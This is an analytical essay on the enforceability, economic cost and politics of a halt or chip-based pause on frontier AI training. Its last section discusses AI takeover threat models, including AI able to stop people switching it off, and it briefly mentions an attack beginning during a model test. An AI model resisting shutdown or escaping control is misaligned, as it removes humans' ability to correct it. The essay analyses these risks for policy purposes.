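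Researchers may be easier to track than small computing clusters. Scher puts the number who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview them regularly and notice if some disappeared into a secret programme. He would pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The SEC, an American financial regulator, already gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher's model for inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice. No member has ever used that right, so nobody knows how well it would work. Scher also includes lie detectors among his measures, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

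Developers that stay in business could have permanent auditors. To protect trade secrets, AI tools could check the developers' code for forbidden experiments and report only violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the tools checked all the code and that nobody had fooled them.

Scher expects much of a halt's effect to come from the legal ban itself, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He guesses that total effort in frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a fall to 10 per cent would turn a threefold yearly improvement into one of about 12 per cent, and a hundredfold fall in needed compute would take 42 years. Even if progress had been at the sixtyfold rate before the halt, that fall would take eleven years.

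Progress would probably slow less than effort, because many of the thousands of people working on the same problems duplicate one another's work, and the keenest tenth would be likely to carry on. If progress depended on the square root of effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent would reduce the speed of progress only to about a third. The hundredfold fall would then take about thirteen years starting from the threefold rate, and three and a half starting from the sixtyfold rate.

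AI systems that did the research themselves would largely escape such a ban, because they are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, particularly if small models that run on home computers become good enough. Scher's list therefore includes preventing anyone from developing or spreading AI that can do frontier research, though by late 2026 companies were already reporting that AI did a large part of their research. AI systems on declared chips would be easier to monitor than researchers, because people object less to constant surveillance of software.

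### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed a "hardwired pause" that would gradually retire the training-capable chips that the draft treaty keeps working under guard.

*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, a newspaper article by the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen with Fithian and Holliday, sets out the steps of a pause. Governments would stop the production of training-capable chips and control the sale of lithography machines and rare earths. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly. As these became plentiful, owners would retire the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Until then, governments would register the older chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Eichengreen and his coauthors conclude that a worldwide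 pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. They would also allow a few internationally run sites where scientists could openly use training-capable chips.

The plan avoids the growing stock of training-capable chips that worried critics of Plan A. After a successful hardwired pause, there would be plenty of AI hardware, but little of it could train a successor model. A country that broke the agreement would first have to make new chips, and its rivals would probably notice.

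The chips are at different stages of development. The most restrictive kind has a model's weights etched into its circuits, so it can't run any other model. AI Central's *Hardwired*, an article in a technology newsletter, describes one from Taalas, a Toronto start-up. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights, and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Taalas claims it is 74 times as fast per user as an Nvidia H200, but nobody has published independent tests.

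If such chips could run frontier models, governments could restrict high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the two inputs that go almost entirely into AI chips, without stopping inference. But a frontier model is far larger than one chip can hold. If Taalas stores each weight in four bits, as its chief executive's description suggests, one chip holds about four gigabytes. A model with a terabyte of weights would need about 250 such chips, compared with sixteen H100s. The design also allows small adjustments to the etched model.

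Few customers now want a chip that can run only one model, because a better model arrives within months. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to remove that objection, since the chip's model would stay up to date.

The industry's other inference hardware still relies on general chips. AI systems first process the user's whole prompt at once, then generate the answer one piece at a time. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, partnerships between the main manufacturers in 2025 and 2026 gave generation to specialised chips and kept powerful general processors for the prompt. Those processors can also train models, so a hardwired pause would need a replacement for them. A programmable replacement would be hard to restrict to inference, because training and inference consist largely of the same multiplications. Holliday says that inference-only chips would limit certain operations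 that training needs, and that makers could set them up to run only approved models. That sounds plausible, but factories would have to produce enormous numbers of these chips before owners could retire the old ones.

For the first several years, the pause would therefore rely on the same methods as the draft treaty. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge this in Mint, warning that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. They add that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

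How long a pause could be enforced depends on how many chips the census misses. Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 training-capable chips, and the model that the pause must prevent would need ten times Astra's compute, or about five million chip-months. With today's methods, the state would need almost 42 years to train it. Training would take one year once methods had improved 42-fold, which would happen after about three and a half years at the threefold annual rate or eleven months at the sixtyfold rate. If the state had hidden only 1,000 chips, it would take about five and a half years or a year and a half, respectively, for methods to improve enough to train the model in one year.

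For the pause to last ten years against the state with 10,000 chips, the compute requirement could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.45 a year. Both published rates, threefold and sixtyfold a year, are far above that limit. If research slowed to a tenth of its speed, they would drop to 1.12, well inside the limit, and 1.5, just outside it. Hidden chips would also break down over the decade, and the state could not easily replace them. A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate if governments find nearly all the existing chips and also hold back research, but it is too optimistic if they control only new chips.

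## Testing whether the economy could bear a halt

Governments that could detect nearly every violation would still abandon a halt if their economies could not bear it. Donald Trump's former AI czar said, "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the US economy," according to *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, a page from the news aggregator AllMind. The page attributes 1.52 of the 2.0 percentage points of US growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI-related spending. Others say that a halt would cause a recession today and will be infeasible in a few years because companies are investing and borrowing so much.

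### Four costs that people add together

A halt could reduce a country's current output if people had to stop using AI at work. Customers would bear most of that loss, and AI companies would lose their sales. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at a little under $300 billion, which is about 0.9 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Customers presumably get at least that much value from AI, or they would not pay for it.

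Companies might also stop building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the recent increase went on imports. If that share holds for the whole sum, a complete stop would mean that foreign suppliers lost about $630 billion a year in sales, and American builders, electricians and manufacturers about $210 billion.

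Shareholders would lose money if a halt lowered AI companies' share prices, and lenders would lose money if data-centre owners could not repay their debts. Everyone would also miss the benefits of the models that a halt prevented. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from a few percentage points of GDP over a decade to much more, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. The largest estimates assume that AI speeds up innovation, and many supporters of a halt most fear AI that speeds up its own development.

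Adding these four costs together counts some losses twice. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and much of an AI company's expected profit comes from models it has yet to train. The fall in its share price is therefore partly the same loss as the forgone benefit. A fall in share prices also reduces output only if shareholders spend less or companies can no longer raise money, so a trillion-dollar fall does not mean a trillion dollars of lost output.

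### Where the growth figures come from

The most famous figure, that AI spending produced 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, traces back to a post on X by Furman in September 2025. He calculated that without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

That subtraction leaves out imports. GDP includes companies' investment but excludes what the country imports. Suppose an economy grows by $100 billion in a year when companies buy an extra $90 billion of AI equipment, $70 billion of it from abroad. The equipment adds only $20 billion to GDP, a fifth of the growth, and the rest of the economy adds $80 billion. Subtracting the whole $90 billion would wrongly attribute nine-tenths of the growth to AI.

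Economists who allow for imports get much smaller estimates. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) contrasts the estimates of 92 and 39 per cent for 2025 with Goldman Sachs's finding that AI investment made "basically zero" difference. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found a very large boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025 but a smaller contribution to GDP growth. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* compared AI-related investment with its earlier trend and estimated that it made GDP 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger in the second quarter of 2025.

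Furman has since used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect. He finds that data-centre investment had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 per cent with the stock-market boom included. The aggregator's 1.52 points is an annual rate, which implies that AI added nearly 0.4 per cent to GDP in a single quarter. That is more than Furman finds for the whole investment boom since mid-2024, so the aggregator's figure almost certainly does not subtract imports.

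The import problem persists in the latest official figures. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent. But The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reported that the trade deficit rose to nearly a record high, mostly because of imported chips and related equipment.

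AI investment also displaces other investment. Furman reports that non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent in a year, and that higher interest rates hold back housing. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said the buildout was raising prices, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. If data-centre construction stopped, some of its workers and materials would go to other projects, though not immediately, and not always in the same town.

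### Shares and debts

The stock market is a more serious danger. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Furman says their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that their share of the market grew from about a seventh to a quarter. Eurasia Review's *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble* puts the loss from a 30 per cent fall in the market at $24 trillion, which would make the whole market worth about $80 trillion and the seven companies about $20 trillion.

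When share prices fall, shareholders feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. The usual estimate is that spending falls by about three cents a year for each dollar lost, but Furman thinks the effect has been closer to one cent since the pandemic. Eurasia Review's columnist replies that the low figure is partly a result of accounting, since homeowners may regard their higher housing costs as spending while official statistics treat much of that money as saving. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a Banque de France estimate of 2.7 cents, which supports the usual figure. On these estimates, a loss of $20 trillion would cut spending by between $200 billion and $600 billion a year, and the upper half of that range seems more likely.

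The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy exchange, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). The article quotes a strategist who thinks a full AI bust could destroy $20 trillion of wealth but would cause only a mild downturn.

Anthropic went public that week. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and private sales brought the total to more than $107 billion, the largest sum any company has raised in a stock-market debut. The shares closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion at that price, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first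 half of 2026 as $16.3 billion and its adjusted operating income as $1.6 billion.

The listing also spread the risk. Index funds, which buy every company in a market index, may buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Many people saving for a pension would then own a little of Anthropic without having chosen to. The private buyers included Nvidia, TSMC and other chip companies, which could lose sales and the value of their investment if a halt hurt Anthropic.

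Unpaid debts could do more damage than falling share prices, because a lender that loses enough money may be unable to repay its own creditors. Technology companies at first paid for data centres largely out of their profits, but Columbia Business School describes a growing reliance on outside investors, property companies and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Outsiders cannot easily tell who would lose how much.

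Bernstein worries about this borrowing, and about suppliers that invest in their own customers. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, does not expect AI to cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet". Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, is the most pessimistic. He thinks the collapse of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, followed by years of high unemployment. He bases this on the history of burst bubbles. Furman's model instead treats a collapse as roughly the boom in reverse, and predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman warns that it is only one model.

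### What two kinds of halt would cost

These figures allow a rough estimate of what two halts would cost the United States. The milder one stops training but lets people keep using existing models. Suppose it halves both data-centre investment and the value of the seven companies. The stricter one also stops inference. Suppose it ends all that investment and makes the companies' shares worthless. That is harsher than any likely outcome, since most of them sell much besides AI.

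To estimate the benefits lost from future models, suppose that without a halt AI would add 4 per cent to GDP over ten years, half of it through existing models. The table gives each cost as a share of annual GDP.

| Cost | Who bears it | Training stops | Training and inference stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost now | Customers and AI companies | Almost none | At least 0.9% |
| Data-centre spending in the US | Builders and American suppliers | 0.3% | 0.6% |
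| Lower spending after shares fall | Shareholders, then the businesses they buy from | 0.3–0.9% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Future benefits forgone | Everyone | 0.2% in the first year, 2% in the tenth | 0.4% in the first year, 4% in the tenth |

The first three rows add up to between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP for a halt on training, and between 2.1 and 3.3 per cent for a halt on both training and inference. The US economy grew at an average annual rate of 2.8 per cent in the second and third quarters of 2026. If it would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, it would still grow by about 2 per cent in the first year of a training halt. Stopping inference as well could lead to anything from slow growth to a mild recession.

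The table leaves out unpaid debts, because no reliable figure for the losses exists, and the further spending cuts of people who lose their jobs. Either could turn the milder halt into a recession. The table also leaves out what governments might do to help. A halt on training would probably leave data-centre owners with too much capacity at first, so the price of computing would fall. AI companies that rent chips would benefit, but the data-centre owners might struggle to repay their loans.

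Furman fears that companies would use a recession to replace workers with AI and never rehire them, according to International Business Times UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. A training halt would not prevent this, because existing models could still do the work.

### Growth that investors have already paid for

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that their hardwired pause would let countries stop training without giving up the economic benefits of existing models. Nautilus introduced their proposal as one that would not crash the US economy.

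There is a good case that the economy could bear a halt, at least in terms of current output. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres to run them. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that the gains may take time because better and cheaper technology comes first, then wide adoption and investment, and only after that a measurable rise in productivity. So a country that stopped training now would still have most of the gains from existing models ahead of it.

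Share prices could fall in a pause, because investors have paid for growth that it might prevent. At the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 55 times its annualized first-half revenue. Even if its sales had since doubled, the ratio would be about 28, which few investors would pay for a company they expected to stop growing.

Furman suggests that one reason they might pay it is that they see a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world". Suppose investors see a 5 per cent chance that the company will be worth $20 trillion and otherwise expect it to be worth $0.85 trillion. Its expected value would be about $1.8 trillion, which is close to its actual value. If a ten-year pause ruled out the $20 trillion outcome, the shares would lose more than half their value even if no customers left.

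Other effects of a pause could raise AI companies' profits. The companies would save the cost of training, and no rival could make their models obsolete. Eichengreen and his coauthors warn that the existing developers might become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it. Nvidia would be worse off, since the plan would ban its most valuable products. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed training for six weeks in November, but that delay was too short to show how investors would react to a ten-year pause.

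The paper is therefore probably right that its plan would not stop the economy from working, but the plan could still cause a stock-market crash. Econbrowser notes that AI shares, and then consumer spending, could fall just because investors expected a change in policy. So announcing the pause might do much of the financial damage before any factory changed its production.

### Whether waiting makes a halt unaffordable

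The claim that a halt will soon be impossible depends on how fast these costs grow. In Furman's simulation, if data-centre investment keeps rising by half a per cent of GDP each year, it adds 0.7 per cent to GDP by the end of 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2026. The output lost by ending the boom would more than double in about two years but remain below 1 per cent of GDP.

Bernstein says the industry has spent more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030. He estimates that it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue to justify that spending, roughly ten times its current revenue. If companies borrow much of the money, a halt in 2030 could threaten far more lenders than a halt today.

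But if Bernstein is right that AI is probably a bubble, many of those losses will come without a halt. The cost of a halt includes only the losses it would add. If a government stopped training after a crash, much of the money would already be gone, but acting earlier might prevent some bad loans. Bernstein makes a similar argument in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* for slowing construction now, so that spending does not run so far ahead of earnings.

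Dependence on existing models is the better reason to expect that the economy will become unable to bear a halt. A hospital that uses AI to schedule its operations could return to the old method while it still has staff who know it, but ten years later it might have none. A halt on inference would then become harder every year, but a halt on training would leave the hospital's software running.

### Large costs and ruinous ones

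A very costly halt is ruinous in the strict sense only if its cost makes it break down early. Governments have deliberately accepted much larger losses than those in the table without reaching that point.

When governments closed shops, schools and workplaces to slow Covid-19 in 2020, US unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in February to 14.8 per cent in April, and second-quarter output was about 9 per cent below its late-2019 level. Some of that would have happened without the closures, because many people stayed at home out of fear. Output recovered within about a year. The federal government ran a deficit of about $3.1 trillion that fiscal year, much of it to support households and businesses. A ten-year halt would last far longer, but the upper estimate for a training halt, about $400 billion in the first year, is roughly an eighth of that deficit.

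The US government's halt on civilian car production in early 1942, during the Second World War, is a closer parallel to a halt on making training chips. Factories built more than three million cars in 1941 and almost none in 1943, while drivers kept their old ones on the road with rationed petrol and tyres. The industry survived because the government immediately ordered tanks and aircraft from the same factories. Chipmakers under a hardwired pause would similarly need orders for inference chips, which they are not yet ready to make in large numbers.

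For the United States, then, calling a training halt "economically infeasible" mostly means that the country could pay for the halt but may not want to. A financial crisis is the main exception, because a government might abandon the halt to save its banks. It could reduce that risk by lending to solvent firms and guaranteeing some debts, as governments did in 2008 and 2020. A halt that also stopped inference could become ruinous once essential services could no longer work without AI.

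Smaller countries that supply the chips might not be able to absorb the loss. Krugman expects a fall in data-centre spending to hurt mostly Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies together are less than a tenth the size of the American one. If half of America's $630 billion of imports for data centres represents output in those two countries, a complete stop to the spending would cost them about a tenth of their combined GDP, and a training halt that ended half of it would cost them about a twentieth. They could recover some of the loss by making memory and processors for phones and cars, since Jefferson says both kinds of chip are in short supply.

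The United States could fully compensate them at a cost of about 0.9 per cent of its GDP a year, but whether it would depends on politics. Krugman doubts that the White House and Congress could agree on emergency spending even for Americans if the boom collapsed within the next two years.

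## Testing whether governments could choose a halt

Even if inspectors could enforce a halt on training and the US economy could absorb the cost, leaders would still have to want a halt and have the legal power to impose one. They would also need support from the allies that host the chip industry, a rival willing to stop as well, and inspections that both sides would accept. In early December 2026, governments had not fully met any of these conditions, but that alone does not make a halt politically impossible.

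### Leaders and lawmakers in Washington

Donald Trump opposes a halt. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is his name for AI in general. He called it "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. The summit's members include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so he was discouraging allies whose chip industries Washington would need for a halt.

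He had given his main reason in September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. He told reporters that slowing down would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also sees the industry as driving the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed with six technology executives that month is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors.

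Congress is more open to restrictions. Democrats won control of it in November's elections and take over in January. Four proposals would give the government some power to stop AI, but only one clearly covers training.

| Proposal | Power it would create | What it could stop | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new department would write safety rules | Advanced development until the rules exist, and superintelligence permanently | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
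| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Large models already on sale | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could order an emergency shutdown | AI systems in an emergency | Introduced; one sponsor has proposed changes |
| Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government could block unsafe models | Release | Under negotiation before the election |

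Regulators could break up companies that violated Sanders's proposed law, and executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The bipartisan Kill Switch Act is much narrower than its name suggests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training cost over $100 million and the system earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill would not cover it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

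The largest fine is $20 million a day, for defying an emergency order. That comes to $7.3 billion a year, a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Most companies would obey, but one that believed it was close to a decisive lead might defy the order.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement of the FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on an official appointed by the secretary of commerce. If that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the bill as introduced also stops the states from acting.

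The Senate talks are the best evidence that some Republicans would accept binding limits, since John Thune leads the Republican majority and Ted Cruz chairs the commerce committee. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relays Reuters' reporting, companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. But the power to block one unsafe product is much narrower than a general halt to training.

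A Democratic Congress can't impose a halt on its own. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Trump could veto any that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Until his term ends in January 2029, a law imposing a halt needs either his consent or a large number of Republican votes.

### What voters have said

Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Rodriguez does not give the question's wording, which matters because someone could easily answer yes to "Is AI moving too fast?" and no to "Should the government ban the training of more capable models for five years, even if China did not?" The poll is good evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI, but weak evidence that they would support a halt.

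Elections are harder to interpret. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a pause in frontier development and an agency able to "order a pause or command a shutdown", but voters also chose him for his other policies and his party. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI and made it easier for politicians in Washington to discuss a pause openly (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He supports a pause, so he has reason to interpret the results that way.

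Sanders said that Americans voted on 47 local measures about AI data centres in 2026 and approved only one that supported building them, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. These votes are only a rough guide to opinion on a halt. Voters may have been worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and companies also need data centres to run existing models, which a training halt would allow.

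### Whether a president could act without Congress

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter on its plan replied that no law lets anyone do this. Events in 2026 partly support both views.

In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its most capable model at the time. The White House had no specific authority to block the model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it had to consider how a refusal would affect its relations with the administration. The government's arrangement for testing models before release is also voluntary, but the Brennan Center, a legal institute, notes that developers who ignored the government's concerns could face legal and financial retaliation.

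The Commerce Department went further on 12 June, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security, a law and policy site, says officials have sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one for a chatbot is new, and it is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that question. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user sees only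 the model's answers, never its weights or code, and the department has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on this kind of export exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from them. It concludes that the order's legal basis is novel and uncertain.

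Even if the courts accepted that theory, it would cover access to a finished model but not training, since a training run in Texas sends nothing abroad. Officials would have a better case for barring some foreign employees from working with weights, because access to weights probably counts as a release, according to the essay. Losing those employees could slow a laboratory considerably, but the remaining staff could continue.

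Other laws have similar limits:

- Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests, but AEI's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI* finds no clear provision in it for stopping a privately built AI system. Congress wrote its powers over the allocation of materials mainly to increase production.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. An amendment protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise peacetime tariffs.

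Following its reasoning in the tariff case, the court expects clear permission from Congress before a president takes a decision of great economic importance. A halt would surely qualify, because it would affect an industry that invests about 2½ per cent of GDP a year. Before that ruling, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought that existing powers might achieve some of the goals of a licensing system for frontier AI, but that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

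A president who wanted a short halt could still probably get one. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill might comply with a legally doubtful order for weeks or months, particularly if their executives wanted everyone to slow down. Others could sue, as a legal-technology company, rather than Anthropic, did over the June order. Fewer people could sue over a halt on training, because it would not take away anything customers already use. A halt lasting years would probably not survive without a law, because the next president could drop it and any company that changed its mind could challenge it.

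Congress can act much faster than it usually does. The commenter who doubted the AI Futures Project's plan estimated four to six years from the first draft of a bill to an enforceable rule. He noted that Congress took about 15 months to pass its main banking reform after the 2008 crash, and that writing detailed rules often takes another year or two. But another reader pointed out that emergency bills after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic passed within days.

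The difference depends partly on what the law has to do. A system that licenses each model needs staff, tests and procedures, while Congress could write a simple ban on runs above a stated size into the statute. Licensing could start sooner if Congress exempted it from the usual public consultation and White House review, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends. The paper also advises Congress to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, because courts could strike down a system that took licences away without fair procedure.

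### Whether Beijing would agree

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

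When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on American television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Honouring it would not require either country to admit an inspector or stop a training run.

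Xi has expressed concern about losing control of AI. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, he told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But his government reacted angrily to the American calls for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

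That reply does not show how China would respond to a different offer. Amodei wanted to slow American companies while keeping them ahead, partly by denying chips to China. Beijing had little reason to welcome that plan, even if it shared his fear of losing control. A proposal for both countries to stop on equal terms would be a better test of China's attitude.

China's proposals would make some halts harder. Xi promotes open-source AI as a way for developing countries to avoid relying on expensive Western systems, and has suggested a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, he would give up a diplomatic advantage as well as a technology. A halt on training that let countries keep their existing models would conflict less with this policy.

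Inspections are probably the hardest thing for the two governments to accept. Soviet and American inspectors first visited each other's missile sites in 1988, nearly twenty years after the two countries began negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. The public already knew what those weapons could do, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement. Leaders today have had far less time to build trust, and in early December American lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of AI chips to China.

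Barnett suggests that satellite images and similar evidence could provide some information about sensitive sites without a visit. Such evidence might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not what the chips inside a declared one were doing.

### Barnett's five political pathways

Barnett lists five developments that could make it politically difficult to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He only partly explains the ratings, so the last column of this table gives a possible reason for each.

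| Development | Barnett's rating | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Millions of users, businesses and public bodies |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Legislators and officials |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | A few national leaders |
| Nobody will enforce the rules | Reversible | A few national leaders |
| Power spreads to more states, or war breaks out | Difficult | Many governments, perhaps after years of hostility |

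Few people would need to change their minds to reverse any of the three developments he calls reversible. A president who has refused to admit inspectors can admit them next month. Barnett argues similarly that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish a country that cheated, even if they would otherwise be unwilling to threaten sanctions or military force on another country's behalf.

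Company influence is a less convincing case. Barnett expects companies to grow richer and lobby against restraint, as they have against current regulation, and perhaps to use their own AI to persuade the public. He cites one company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Legislators can reverse this influence by ignoring the lobbyists, but only while voters and officials can still inform themselves independently. In 2026, some companies asked for legislation, which weakens his prediction, although they also wanted to keep developing AI. Hendrycks also says that for years companies blocked the narrow technical rules he used to favour.

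Public dependence is difficult to reverse because nobody decides on it. Companies reorganise their work around AI, and people become attached to AI companions. A halt that covered only training would leave both in place. But job losses or criminal use of AI could turn the public against the technology.

An agreement between only the United States and China is worthwhile because the two countries now lead in AI and can bring many allies with them. Geopolitical change could end that. If more countries build frontier models, or stop following either power, an agreement will need more signatories. China's help to developing countries spreads the technology, but it may also make them more willing to follow Beijing into a halt. War between the two powers would be far worse for the chances of a halt, because each side would want to use AI to win.

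"Reversible" also describes only the refusal, not its consequences. Barnett thinks refusing inspections can lead directly to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. A leader who refuses inspections in 2027 and accepts them in 2029 may by then need to control every small cluster that can run such a model.

### Losing the will to stop

Some writers on AI risk distinguish two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from switching them off. The soft one comes when people could still switch the systems off but would never choose to, because economies, armies and personal relationships depend too heavily on them. On this view, the soft point is about as difficult to recover from as the hard one and will probably come first.

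The idea builds on an older one. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. The definition includes losing influence as well as losing technical control. He expected that this day might come years before any obvious milestone in AI capability.

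People have already resisted the withdrawal of a model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after users protested. Giving up an AI system in wartime would be much harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations.

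One objection is that political will fluctuates. A government that does not want a halt this year may want one after an accident, so its current lack of interest does not show that it has passed a point of no return. Supporters of the idea reply that they mean a more permanent change. Institutions might become so dependent on AI companies and their products that no official, legislator or court could form an independent judgement about restraining them. The public could still become alarmed, but nobody with power would act on it.

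One sceptic has suggested several ways the political will for a halt could return. Xi might decide that superintelligence threatened China, commission a secret study of how to prevent it, and then demand international negotiations. In a democracy, mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI party to power, though elections every few years could be too slow. Both examples assume that a leader can still hear warnings and give effective orders, and captive institutions would prevent that.

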